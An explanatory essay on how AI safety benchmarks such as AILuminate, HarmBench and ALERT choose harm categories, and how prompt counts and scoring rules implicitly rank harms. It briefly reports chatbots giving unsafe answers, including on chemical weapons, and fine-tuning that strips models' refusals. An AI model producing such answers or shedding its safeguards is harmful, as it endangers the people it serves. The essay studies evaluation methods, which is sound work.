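# Choosing which harms to test for in AI safety evaluation, and how the choice ranks their severity

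## What a safety test samples, and in what sense the sample ranks harms

An AI safety test measures how often an AI system behaves harmfully, usually before its developer releases it or a customer buys it. Most such tests are of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People can send a chatbot endlessly many requests, so testers write a limited sample, send it, and count the harmful answers. They first have to decide which kinds of harm the requests will cover, such as weapons, fraud, self-harm, or defamation. That decision also determines how much each kind of harm can affect the result.

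Safety tests come in two main forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. In red teaming, people or other programs probe a system for harmful behaviour without a fixed set of items. Both require choosing which harms to test for, but the choice is easier to see in a benchmark because people can count the items.

### From a list of harms to a decision

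AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, has all the usual parts. It starts from a taxonomy, the full list of harm categories that its makers recognise (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The twelve categories include violent crimes, hate and privacy. Two others, discussed below, are "nonviolent crimes", which covers fraud, theft, drug-making and hacking, and "defamation", which covers verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation.

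MLCommons then paid outside suppliers to write prompts, the requests that go to the system. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. In some, the imaginary user asks for the harmful thing outright. In others, the user knows a little about safety measures and adds a cover story, such as being an AI safety researcher. The system answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

A judge then labels each answer as violating the taxonomy's rules or not. Having people judge that many answers would be slow and hard to repeat consistently, so the judge is a group of language models. A program combines their verdicts, and people check a small share. The violation rate is the percentage of answers labeled as violating. MLCommons computes it for each category and for all the answers together, and converts it into a grade. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less. The other grades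 compare the system's rate with that of a reference system, which MLCommons picks from the small, openly available models that do best on the test. A system gets "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference's, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference's.

Ghosh and colleagues explain that the top-level grade, which reduces 12,000 answers to one word, is for nontechnical people who face a yes-or-no question, such as whether to release or buy a system.

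### An icy doorstep

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm, severity, likelihood and risk, which everyday speech mixes up. Ice on a doorstep is a hazard, a possible source of harm. If someone slips and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is the harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be (a broken hip is worse than a bruise), and likelihood is how probable it is that someone will slip. Risk combines likelihood and severity. Ice on a back step that nobody uses is the same hazard and could cause equally severe harm, but the risk is much lower because people are less likely to slip there. When the United Kingdom's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes how serious a hazard is, it also includes the number of people the hazard could affect.

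Chatbot tests mostly detect hazards. An answer that explains how to run a scam is a hazard, but the harm occurs when somebody loses their savings to the scam, which does not happen during a test. Ghosh and colleagues note that they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

Test results also leave out likelihood, because the testers decide how often each kind of request comes up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On one benchmark, it failed to refuse 2.2% of the self-harm prompts and 4.9% of the hate prompts, a gap of roughly two to one. Multiplying those rates by how often each subject appeared in a large collection of real conversations widened the gap to about six to one. Pass/fail rates also leave out severity, because they count a trivial failure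 the same as a terrible one. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on such rates.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose a team can use at most 1,000 prompts to test for two kinds of harm, help with illegal activity and false stories about celebrities. How should it divide the prompts between them?

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, most of them doctoral students. One student had filled most of a dataset with illegal suggestions, which they called "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. The researchers concluded that choosing categories and examples inherently involves ranking harms.

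That conclusion needs an argument, since a list of things to test does not look like a ranking. Every prompt costs money to write, run and judge. Another interviewee, who had helped run a contest that produced more than two million chats, thought it infeasible to hire people to look through them all. Because the budget is limited, each prompt about tax fraud leaves less money for prompts about other harms, such as an invented story about an actor's arrest.

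The score depends only on the system's answers to the prompts the team sent. If none of those prompts concern celebrities, the system could make up crimes about any number of actors without changing its score. A category of harm therefore influences the score only if the test includes it. When someone uses the score to decide whether to release the system, the choice of categories influences that decision too.

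AILuminate's human annotators must mark an answer as unacceptable if it breaks the rules of any category, whichever category the prompt came from. A category with a written definition but no prompts could therefore still raise the violation rate slightly, if a model broke that category's rules when answering a prompt from another. A harm missing from the taxonomy could not affect the rate in this way.

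The same argument fits in one line. For a test with k categories, the overall score is

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

where each v is the violation rate within a category, each w is that category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the team simply pools all its answers and takes the percentage that violate the rules, each category's weight is its share of the prompts. With 900 prompts on illegal activity and 100 on celebrities, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Every harm that the team left out is in the sum as well, with a weight of 0.

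Weights of this kind are implicit in the item counts and the scoring rule, but some benchmarks state them. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark for the software that surrounds AI agents, calculates its standardised total by weighting each family's average score by that family's share of the 328 items. The scores reflect how early the system contains an attack, not how much damage the attack would do. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a benchmark for the security of AI-written code, goes further by assigning a severity weight to each test case and another weight to each scenario. It also reports a score with every weight set to 1, so readers can see how much the weighting matters.

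Economists and statisticians used this sum long before AI testers did. They use it to build composite indicators, single numbers such as the Human Development Index that combine several measurements. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes all weights as value judgements, however they are chosen. This includes equal weights, which imply that every component is worth the same.

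The handbook also explains that a weight in this kind of sum sets a rate of exchange. With the 900/100 split, a system can get nine percentage points worse on celebrity stories and make up for it by getting one point better on illegal activity. Here the sample literally ranks harms, because the team has set how much of one kind of failure offsets another. If a harm has weight 0, the system can get much worse on it without changing the sum.

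Dividing 1,000 test prompts among harms closely resembles one standard way of setting the weights of an index. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a method in which experts distribute a budget of, say, 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to those they consider more important. The experts know that they are judging importance, but a team dividing prompts may believe that it is only planning its work.

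### Leaving a harm out without thinking it mild

The most serious objection to this argument is that people leave categories out for reasons unrelated to how bad they think the harm is. Someone who raises it can accept all of the arithmetic and still deny that the choice of categories ranks harms by severity.

Difficulty is one such reason. An interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that machines cannot reliably judge some categories, such as instructions for making poison gas, where a professional has to assess whether the answer is accurate. A team without a chemist might skip that category, but the omission would not imply that the team considers poison gas a mild harm. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues report in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that crowdsourced teams working under time limits typically kept to areas where attacks succeeded easily, so harder areas may have gone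 completely untested. The student with the illegal suggestions also gave "straightforward" as a reason, alongside "important".

A team may also think a harm is severe but very unlikely, and prefer to use its prompts where the risk is higher. Or the harm may be easy to fix. If a simple filter on the names of public figures would stop most false celebrity stories, installing it could make more sense than measuring the problem. Or another test may cover the harm. The first version of AILuminate leaves out social bias, for instance, while a separate group supported by MLCommons works on a way to measure it. Some omissions are quality control. One interviewee deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

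The number of prompts in a category is an equally poor guide to how severe a team considers that harm. A failure that occurs once in a thousand answers takes many thousands of prompts to measure well, so a careful team might give a category more prompts because violations in it are rare, even if it considers them no worse than other violations.

A test's overall score doesn't depend on why a category was left out, although the reason matters when judging what the team believes. A category dropped because the team had no chemist has the same weight in the score as one dropped out of indifference. It therefore helps to distinguish the stated ranking, which is the order of severity that the test's makers say they hold, from the effective ranking, which is the order that the test applies through each category's influence on the result.

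Paruolo and colleagues make much the same distinction for indices, between a variable's target importance and its actual importance, and show that the two can differ even when an index's makers try to match them. They imagine a university dean who says that publications, teaching and administrative work matter equally, and rates her staff by giving each a weight of one third. If publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two scores each have a variance of 1, publications account for about 78% of the variation in the final index and largely determine who ranks highest.

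The same thing can happen when a test compares AI systems. If every system on the market refuses nearly all requests for illegal help, but they differ widely in how often they refuse celebrity stories, the 100 celebrity prompts may determine which system looks safest, even though the team gave them a tenth of the weight and considered them the lesser problem.

The choice of categories does not, by itself, reveal how severe the test's makers think each harm is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues could infer this in the student's case because the student told them. But whatever the makers' motives, the selection of categories, the item counts and the scoring rule together produce an effective ranking of harms. Anyone who reads the overall score as a measure of how safe a system is treats that ranking as if it were a ranking of severity. Someone who reads the same score as "how this system did on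 these 1,000 prompts" does not make that mistake, though a single grade for a yes-or-no decision hardly encourages that reading.

The reasons for leaving a harm out also differ in how well they justify giving it zero weight. If another test covers the harm, the omission does little damage, as long as whoever makes the decision looks at both results. An easy fix is a good reason once someone has put it in place and checked that it works. An unlikely harm deserves a small weight, and zero can be close enough. Difficulty of testing is a much worse reason, because poison gas is just as dangerous when grading the answers requires a chemist. In that case, the effective ranking places the harm at the very bottom, although the testers themselves would probably place it near the top.

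Readers can tell these cases apart only if the makers explain what they left out and why, and most do not. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 benchmarks specified the risks they did not cover. Companies' own red teaming is even less transparent. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the major AI companies often take it as given that their systems will produce harmful content, but much more rarely discuss how they determine what counts as harmful. Some early red teams began work while their designers were still unsure which harms to probe for. Such a team has no stated ranking to compare with its effective one.

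One test does not reliably cover the harms that another leaves out. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an analysis of existing measures for AI ethics, found that they concentrate on a limited set of well-established hazards. If harms are often left out because they are difficult to test, different teams will tend to leave out the same ones, and those harms can end up with zero weight in many benchmarks.

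## How benchmark makers choose their harm categories

Benchmark makers may write down criteria and include every harm that meets them, pick the harms they consider worst and most common, copy the list of uses that AI companies forbid, or compile a list from laws and regulations. In practice these methods overlap, and makers often drop categories afterwards because they are hard to test.

### Thirteen categories and seven tests

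AILuminate grew out of a trial version called v0.5. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe how the working group drew up its list of hazards. A few of the authors did most of the work over ten weeks. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 datasets, interviewed 12 experts from civil society, and revised their definitions as they wrote prompts. They gave priority to hazards that met at least one of three criteria:

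- Countries widely recognise the resulting harm as illegal.
- The harm poses particularly heightened risks to society. The examples were election misinformation and help with developing weapons of mass destruction.
- The harm poses particularly heightened risks to individuals. The example was giving out private information about someone.

The group listed thirteen categories but wrote prompts for only seven: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It postponed specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content, citing "feasibility constraints". The group had given weapons, elections and privacy as examples of heightened risk, but it wrote prompts only for weapons.

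The choice of judge was probably one of the constraints. The group labeled the answers with LlamaGuard, a ready-made filter from Meta whose categories covered violence and hate, criminal planning, weapons, drugs, self-harm and sexual content. None of them concerned false statements, so LlamaGuard would have had little basis for flagging an answer that gave the wrong polling date or made up a crime. This can't fully explain what the group postponed, because it also postponed sexual content, which the filter did cover.

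Feasibility also limited what the group could ask within the seven categories. It wanted to publish its prompts, so it left out specialist terms that might help someone cause harm, accepting that this made the prompts less effective. It skipped questions whose danger depends on who is asking, such as what games 15-year-old boys like, which could come from a parent or a predator. It also lacked the resources to test for false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. The loss of specialist terms probably matters most for weapons, because the dangerous questions there are technical. Without those terms, a benchmark can cover nerve gas but ask about it only as a layperson would.

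Vidgen and colleagues compared their seven tested categories with 17 other taxonomies and found that 11 included at least six of the seven. They had studied more than 25 taxonomies while writing their own for MLCommons, so the overlap may partly reflect copying rather than independent agreement about which harms matter. Nearly all of the other taxonomies also had categories that theirs lacked, such as misinformation and profanity.

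### Severity, prevalence and earlier research

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) designed *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* as a quick first check, made up of requests that a model should refuse in almost any application. They explicitly used severity to choose its five harm areas, along with prevalence and the amount of earlier work documenting each harm's effects. The areas are child abuse, physical harm, scams and fraud, illegal and highly regulated items, and a combined area for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

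These criteria are sensible but can conflict. Scams are far more common than bombings but usually do much less damage to each victim. The researchers explain their choice by citing a range of academic work and company policies, but they give no severity ratings or prevalence figures and do not say how they weighed the two. A reader therefore can't tell why scams were included and election misinformation was not. Each included area received 20 prompts, whatever its severity.

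The third criterion favours familiar harms. Researchers had studied online fraud and self-harm for years before chatbots became popular, so benchmark makers had plenty to cite. A harm that chatbots made common, such as unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, starts with almost no literature. If benchmark makers wait for published research, and researchers study what the benchmarks measure, such a harm could stay off the lists for a long time.

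### Copying the rules of AI companies

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a single summary of the usage policies in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI tell customers what they may not do with a model. Several of the authors used the summary as a guide to write requests that they thought would break laws or widely held norms. They sorted these requests into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm.

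Mazeika and colleagues say these categories roughly reflect the areas of most concern for malicious use, citing recent regulatory discussion and high-profile lawsuits against AI companies. Lawsuits are a good guide to what worries the companies but a poorer guide to severity, because suing requires money and legal standing.

The team also screened individual requests to make sure that a good share of them asked for something a search engine could not easily provide. As a check, one author googled 20 requests from each of three datasets. About half of the requests from two older datasets were searchable, but none of the HarmBench requests that came with specific background material were. This check is relevant to severity because an answer that anyone can find in ten minutes adds little harm.

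The team also removed or rewrote requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, a screen that had less to do with severity. One of its examples is a question about inserting custom DNA into a virus, which students and researchers plausibly ask far more often than would-be attackers. The screen makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model refuses what it clearly should, because a developer might reasonably let the model answer the DNA question. But it can exclude a request because most people who make it are harmless, no matter how much damage the others could do.

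Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, followed company policies more closely. They studied whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. They took 11 categories from the policies of OpenAI and Meta and collected 30 requests for each. A ban by one company could be enough to include a category, as with economic harm (gambling and multi-level marketing, for instance) and political campaigning, which only OpenAI's policy covered.

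Qi and colleagues left out three uses that OpenAI prohibited: tailored legal advice, diagnosing or treating health conditions, and high-risk government decisions, such as those on asylum. They did so because OpenAI's models went along with most such requests anyway. Given a patient's records, for example, a model listed possible diagnoses and proposed a treatment plan.

Leaving out these categories was reasonable for the experiment, since fine-tuning can't weaken a refusal that was never there. But it is the wrong way to choose categories for measuring safety, because it removes the ones the model handles worst. In one set-up, before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with about six of the 330 requests, or 1.8%. If each of the three missing categories had contained 30 requests and the model had complied with all 90, the figure would have been about 23%.

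Benchmark makers have good reason to use company policies, because the companies see what people try to do with their models and it is fair to ask whether a model follows its own maker's rules. But a usage policy lists things that customers must not do, so it is unlikely to include harms, such as overreliance, that arise when customers use the product as the company hopes.

### Compiling laws and policies

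*AIR-Bench 2024* tried to avoid a narrow list of harms by drawing on more documents. It collected 314 risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and arranged them in a hierarchy, one level of which has 45 categories. It then compared those 45 categories with the coverage of three earlier benchmarks, HarmBench, SALAD-Bench, and HEx-PHI (the set of requests from Qi and colleagues). For 21 of the categories, at most one of the three benchmarks had a test.

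Reading more documents produces a broader list of harms, although two thirds of these documents are company policies, which have gaps. The list does not rank the harms by severity. A regulation on election interference and a company's ban on spam each add an item, with no indication of which harm is worse.

Yu and colleagues credit the taxonomy behind AIR-Bench with making clear whose values define harm. The taxonomy includes a new kind of harm only after a government or company has written it down. Yu and colleagues point out that its makers acknowledge the need for periodic updates but do not specify what risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks.

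### Where a false celebrity story belongs

If a chatbot invented a news story about police arresting a living actor for assault, the makers of these benchmarks would put it in quite different harm categories.

| Benchmark | Where the story belongs | Does it have prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (2023) | Nowhere | No |
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | Fraud and deception | The category has 30, on any kind of deception |
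| HarmBench (2024) | Misinformation, alongside propaganda and election interference | Yes, as one type of misinformation |
| MLCommons v0.5 (2024) | Defamation | No, only a definition |
| AILuminate v1.0 (2025) | Defamation | Yes, as many as any other category |

The heading affects whom the testers treat as the victim. Fraud harms the reader who believes the story, misinformation harms the public, and defamation harms the actor. If the chatbot had instead made up the actor's endorsement of a presidential candidate, that would still be misinformation, but probably not defamation, because an endorsement need not damage anyone's reputation. It also would not have fit the elections category in v0.5, which covered errors about electoral systems and processes, such as the date or place of a vote.

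A broad category also makes it easy to leave out a specific harm without readers noticing. A team with 30 requests to cover all kinds of fraud and deception might include several about defamation or none, and the category would have the same name either way.

AILuminate v1.0 gave defamation its own prompts and grade, so a chatbot that readily makes up arrests can now get a poor defamation grade. Testing with v0.5 would almost certainly have missed the problem. Ghosh and colleagues also narrowed the definition, which in v0.5 covered damage to "a person's reputation". In v1.0 the person has to be alive for an answer to be unacceptable, and a chatbot may defame fictional characters and people who died at least 25 years ago. People who died more recently fall into neither group.

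v1.0 moved elections from a separate category into "specialized advice", which also covers finance, health and law. An answer may give such advice as long as it includes a disclaimer, and the guidelines tell annotators not to check whether the advice is accurate. An answer with the wrong election date therefore passes if it also tells the reader to verify the date. MLCommons had singled out election misinformation in 2024 as a heightened risk to society, but it now checks answers about elections for disclaimers rather than accuracy. Feasibility may again be the reason, since a disclaimer is much easier to check than a fact.

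### The law as a measure of severity

Most of these lists take illegality into account in some way. MLCommons made it a criterion, Mazeika and colleagues looked for requests that violate "laws or norms", and one of the 11 categories that Qi and colleagues used is "illegal activity".

Relying on the law means a team of engineers doesn't have to impose its own views, because when nearly every country punishes something, people with very different values agree that it is wrong. For example, the v0.5 paper cites the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice, a set of model laws for countries rebuilding their legal systems after a war. Legal definitions, which lawyers have argued over for years, also help annotators agree on where a category ends.

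But illegal acts vary widely in how bad they are. Criminal law ranks their severity by the length of the sentence, and benchmark makers mostly ignore that ranking. MLCommons used it only to set a minimum. In v0.5 it left out offences that ordinarily bring only a municipal fine, such as littering and speeding, and acts that ordinarily bring only civil penalties, such as breach of contract. It treated everything above that minimum alike. The nonviolent crimes in v0.5 included both modern slavery and fake goods. In AILuminate they include labour trafficking and vandalism, and an answer that helps with either counts as a violation, with no grading by severity. Sentence lengths would be a crude measure, since countries disagree about them too, but they would at least separate slavery from vandalism.

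A list restricted to crimes would leave out the celebrity story, even if the story ended the actor's career, because defamation is mainly a civil matter in England and most of the United States. MLCommons could cover the story only by giving defamation a separate category.

Some very serious harms are legal. Suicide and eating disorders are not crimes in most countries, and MLCommons could admit them because it had criteria besides illegality. Smoking did not get in. It kills millions of people a year, far more than murder does, yet AILuminate's self-harm rules allow an answer that encourages it, because smokers are not trying to hurt themselves. (An answer that called smoking safe would break the rules on specialised advice.)

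The hate category has a similar gap. Vidgen and colleagues drew on discrimination law to choose which groups it covers. AILuminate's rules for hate allow an answer to dehumanise people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. Governments have often killed large numbers of people for their politics, though there may be good legal reasons for excluding these groups.

Countries also disagree about what is illegal. The v0.5 list of sex-related crimes included prostitution, which is legal in Germany and New Zealand. AILuminate's examples no longer mention it. Growing a few cannabis plants at home is legal in most of Canada but a serious crime in Singapore. AILuminate applies the same rules everywhere, so it is unclear which country's law applies to its ban on helping people make drugs "unlawfully".

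Criminal law deals with wrongdoers, so categories based on it also tend to describe what a bad person might do with a chatbot. They fit less well when a chatbot tells an ordinary user the wrong dose of a medicine, because nobody involved has committed a crime.

Vidgen and colleagues recognised several of these problems in the v0.5 paper. They wrote that legality varies between jurisdictions, that laws can have surprising gaps, and that deciding whether an activity is legal takes trained expertise. So they did not define their categories by legality alone, though they called it a key part of their motivation for including certain harms. That seems about right for deciding what belongs on a list, since something most of the world has outlawed is probably worth testing for. But the absence of a law is weak evidence that a harm can be left out, and legality gives almost no help in ranking harms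 within the legal group or within the illegal one.

### What AILuminate's disclaimers settle

MLCommons could reply that it never set out to rank harms, since it did not design its taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Ghosh and colleagues also list what the benchmark does not cover, including bias, inaccurate medical advice, and "untestable" hazards such as environmental impact. They let adopters of the standard switch off the two "contextual" categories, sexual content and specialised advice, in applications where they are harmless.

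The statement about actual harm protects MLCommons from the accusation that it considers defamation as bad as anthrax. But people who use the overall grade to decide whether to release or buy a system need to know about actual harm.

The trial version, v0.5, avoided this difficulty because Vidgen and colleagues withheld the names of all 13 models they tested and told readers not to use the results to assess safety. Its lack of prompts about elections therefore could not have led anyone to buy the wrong chatbot. A similar warning is much less effective in a benchmark meant to inform such purchases.

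Listing what the benchmark leaves out is more useful, because readers then know what to look for elsewhere. Bias also shows how the form of a test limits its categories. AILuminate scores one answer at a time, and a single answer often can't reveal bias. A warm reply about a girl who takes up ballet is harmless by itself, and becomes a problem only if the same system is noticeably less warm about a boy who does so. The group working on bias therefore writes pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and compares the sentiment of the two answers.

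Letting users switch categories off comes closest to answering the criticism that a benchmark's choice of categories ranks harms, because it openly gives users part of the decision. A company that sells erotic fiction has no reason to mark its model down for writing erotica. But users can switch off only two of the 12 categories, and they can't give any category more weight. A newspaper that worries mainly about defamation can look at the separate defamation grade, but it can't make defamation count for more in the overall grade.

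Deciding which categories are optional is also a kind of ranking. Ghosh and colleagues describe the other ten as a minimum of safety for the international AI community. That minimum includes defamation but not advice on health or elections. A research tool for lawyers might reasonably do without disclaimers on legal advice, but it is harder to think of an application in which wrong information about how to vote does no harm.

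## How item counts and scoring rules turn into weights

After the makers of a benchmark choose its categories, they decide how many prompts to write for each one and how to combine the results. Either decision can change which of two systems is rated safer, even when both systems' answers stay the same.

### Two models and a choice of splits

The team tests two imaginary models for the two kinds of harm from earlier, help with illegal activity and false stories about celebrities. Model A fails on 1% of the illegal-activity prompts and 9% of the celebrity prompts. Model B fails on 4% and 2%. The team has 1,000 prompts and scores each model by the percentage of its answers that fail across both kinds of harm.

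| Prompts on illegal activity / celebrities | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 1.8% | 3.8% | A |
| 500 / 500 | 5% | 3% | B |
| 100 / 900 | 8.2% | 2.2% | B |

With the 900/100 split, A fails on 18 prompts, 9 of each kind, while B fails on 38, made up of 36 illegal-activity prompts and 2 celebrity prompts. With an even split, A fails on 50 and B on 30.

Which model looks safer depends on p, the share of prompts about illegal activity. A's failure rate, in per cent, is p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 8p. B's is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. A looks safer when 9 − 8p is less than 2 + 2p, or when p is more than 0.7. With 700 prompts on illegal activity and 300 on celebrities, both models fail on 3.4% of prompts.

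Suppose the team keeps an even split but decides that illegal help is worse, and counts each failure there s times. A's total is then proportional to s + 9 and B's to 4s + 2, so A looks safer when s is more than 7/3, which is also the ratio of 700 prompts to 300. Writing 7/3 times as many prompts about a harm therefore has the same effect on the comparison as treating each failure as 7/3 times as bad.

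Item counts and scoring rules can also be combined. If the team writes n₁ and n₂ prompts for the two categories and counts each failure s₁ or s₂ times, A looks safer whenever (n₁s₁)/(n₂s₂) is more than 7/3. Because only the products n₁s₁ and n₂s₂ affect the score, nobody can tell from it whether illegal activity dominates because the team thought it worse or because its prompts were easier to write.

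A team can also contradict its own values this way. If it believes that illegal help is three times as bad, it should prefer A, whose weighted failures total 12 (3 + 9), against 14 (12 + 2) for B. But if it splits its prompts evenly and counts all failures alike, it will recommend B.

### Falcon, OLMo and chemical weapons

Real results contain pairs like A and B. *ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on about 15,000 plain prompts in 32 narrow categories. Its overall score is also a pooled rate, but of safe answers, so higher is better.

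Falcon scored 88.1% overall and OLMo 85.9%, but OLMo did better in all five weapons categories. On chemical weapons, it gave unsafe answers to about 10% of the prompts, against about 20% for Falcon. Falcon scored higher overall partly because it did better in all eight categories on sexual content and regulated substances, which include pornography, alcohol and tobacco. It also did much better on suicide, so there is some reason to rank it higher. But someone worried mainly about weapons would want OLMo, and would pick Falcon if they went by the overall score.

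The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two systems only when each does better than the other in at least one category. In the same results, Llama 2 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all 32 categories, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead.

To build *ALERT*, Tedeschi and colleagues started with requests that red-teamers had sent to an Anthropic model and kept about 10,000 that fitted their categories. They then used templates to bring every category with fewer than 100 prompts up to at least that number. Above that minimum, a category's weight depended a good deal on what the red-teamers had chosen to try.

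The researchers suggest that users drop categories that don't suit them, such as cannabis, which is legal in some countries. GPT-4 answered only 82% of the cannabis prompts safely, compared with 99.2% of all prompts, so its score would rise if a user set the weight of cannabis to zero.

### How hate came to fill 63% of a benchmark

For v0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues had experts write 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb". Templates turned each fragment into many prompts, in which a user might ask how to make a bomb, announce a plan to make one, or mention having made one. The experts spread their fragments fairly evenly over the seven categories, but the prompts made from them were spread less evenly.

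| Category | Fragments | Prompts | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 | 63% |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 | 12% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 120 | 2,530 | 6% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 110 | 2,290 | 5% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 2,050 | 5% |
| Sex-related crimes | 100 | 2,050 | 5% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 | 4% |

The hate category grew so much because its templates also inserted the names of groups. A single insult could become a prompt about women, another about Muslims, and so on. On average, a hate fragment produced about 270 prompts and a suicide fragment about 20. The violent crimes templates inserted the names of terrorist groups, which also increased that category's number of prompts, but by less.

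Testing many groups makes sense because a model that refuses to insult one group may still insult another. But in a pooled violation rate, hate would have counted 15 times as much as suicide and self-harm, and the paper contains no indication that anyone thought hate was 15 times as important.

The results for the reference models, against which Vidgen and colleagues graded the others, show how pooling would have weighted the categories. The paper lists a violation rate for each category and an overall rate of 1.2%. Pooling the category rates by prompt count also gives 1.2%, and hate accounts for about 70% of that figure. Sex-related crimes had by far the highest violation rate, 3.0%, but account for only about 12%.

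Question counts can end up uneven even when a team aims for balance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, aimed to build a "balanced" dataset. They gathered about 6,000 questions from existing datasets and generated about 15,000 more with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to write harmful questions. They report counts ranging from 86 questions for trade affairs to 964 for theft, although they also describe the dataset as having over 200 per category. In a pooled score, theft would count nearly five times as much as biological and chemical harms, which have 201 questions.

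### From the worst grade to a pooled rate

In v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues graded each category separately, from "low risk" to "high risk", and gave the whole system its worst grade. They chose this rule to reduce the danger of overstating a system's safety. Each category produced one grade whether it had 2,000 prompts or 27,000, so the large number of hate prompts did not determine the overall grade.

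Five of the 13 models were rated "high risk" overall, but only three of those were high risk in every category. The other two would not have received that overall rating if the group had used each model's best grade, another option it mentions.

Ignoring the counts still left the harms with different weights. A "low risk" grade required a violation rate of 0.1% or less, but the other grades compared a model with the reference model for that category. "High risk" meant at least four times the reference's rate. The reference rate was 0.3% for weapons of mass destruction and 3.0% for sex-related crimes, so a model became high risk at 1.2% on weapons but only at 12% on sex-related crimes. Weapons failures counted ten times as much toward a high-risk grade because the reference model made fewer of them, not because anyone had compared the two harms.

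That happens to give weapons a strict limit, which most people would probably want, but it gives child sexual exploitation a limit three times as loose, because the reference rate there was 0.9%. The group had considered fixed limits for every grade. It noted that these would probably have to differ between categories, because some hazards, such as child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk of harm, but it saw no clear way to set them with so little evidence about the safety of these systems.

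AILuminate v1.0 uses a different method. It has 1,000 prompts in each category, as does the practice set that Ghosh and colleagues describe for developers, and its overall score is a pooled violation rate:

S = (number of violating answers ÷ total number of answers) × 100%

MLCommons then divides it by the reference system's score:

S* = S ÷ S(reference)

Unless S is low enough for "Excellent", the grade depends on the ratio of S to the reference score, S*. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 gets "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 gets "Fair". S* is the worse score of the two best small open models, so at least two such models get "Good" or better.

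The overall grade divides by a single reference score, which makes the grading stricter or more lenient but does not favour any category. The weights come from the prompt counts, which are equal, so each category has a weight of one twelfth. Defamation therefore counts as much as child sexual exploitation, and a system that gives ten more violating answers about child sexual exploitation and ten fewer about defamation keeps the same overall score.

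A system could get "Excellent" overall with 12 violating answers, all to prompts about child sexual exploitation. Those answers would be 0.1% of the 12,000 total but 1.2% of the answers in that category. The category's separate grade might well reveal the problem, but the overall grade would not. Under the worst-grade rule from v0.5, a bad grade for child sexual exploitation would have become the overall grade.

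MLCommons still uses this scale for the results it publishes in English and French. It has also reused the taxonomy and grading logic in a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a system's safeguards.

Whatever the scoring rule, the automatic judge's errors also change how much each category counts. If a judge catches 90% of the violations in one category and 45% in another, a violation in the second category has, on average, half the effect on the score. When people checked 660 answers that the judge in v0.5 had flagged as unsafe, they agreed about only 358. They also found 88 unsafe answers among 660 that it had passed. The checked sample was too small for Vidgen and colleagues to break these errors down by category, so nobody knows how much they skewed the results.

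### Is one twelfth each a neutral choice?

Weighting harms equally is as much a value judgement as any other weighting, even though it looks like a refusal to rank them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what the weights should be.

When categories have equal weights, the weight of a type of harm also depends on how the makers divide harms into categories. Three of AILuminate's 12 categories concern sex (sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content), so together they have a quarter of the weight. Nonviolent crimes has one twelfth, although its definition lists six kinds of crime, from labour trafficking to hacking. If MLCommons had made each of the six a category with 1,000 prompts, nonviolent crimes would have had six of the 17 categories and 35% of the weight, even if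 nobody thought those crimes were any worse.

The handbook describes the same problem in indices of countries, where a subject with more indicators gets more weight. It also warns of double counting, where two indicators measure nearly the same thing and that thing gets the weight of both.

Equal counts do help readers compare categories. With a thousand prompts in each, categories with similar violation rates get about equally precise grades. But a team can write equal numbers of prompts and still weight the categories differently when it adds up the results.

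A better argument for equal weights starts from what an overall score ought to measure. Suppose it should reflect the total harm a system is likely to do. Then it should be proportional to

p₁s₁v₁ + p₂s₂v₂ + … + pₖsₖvₖ

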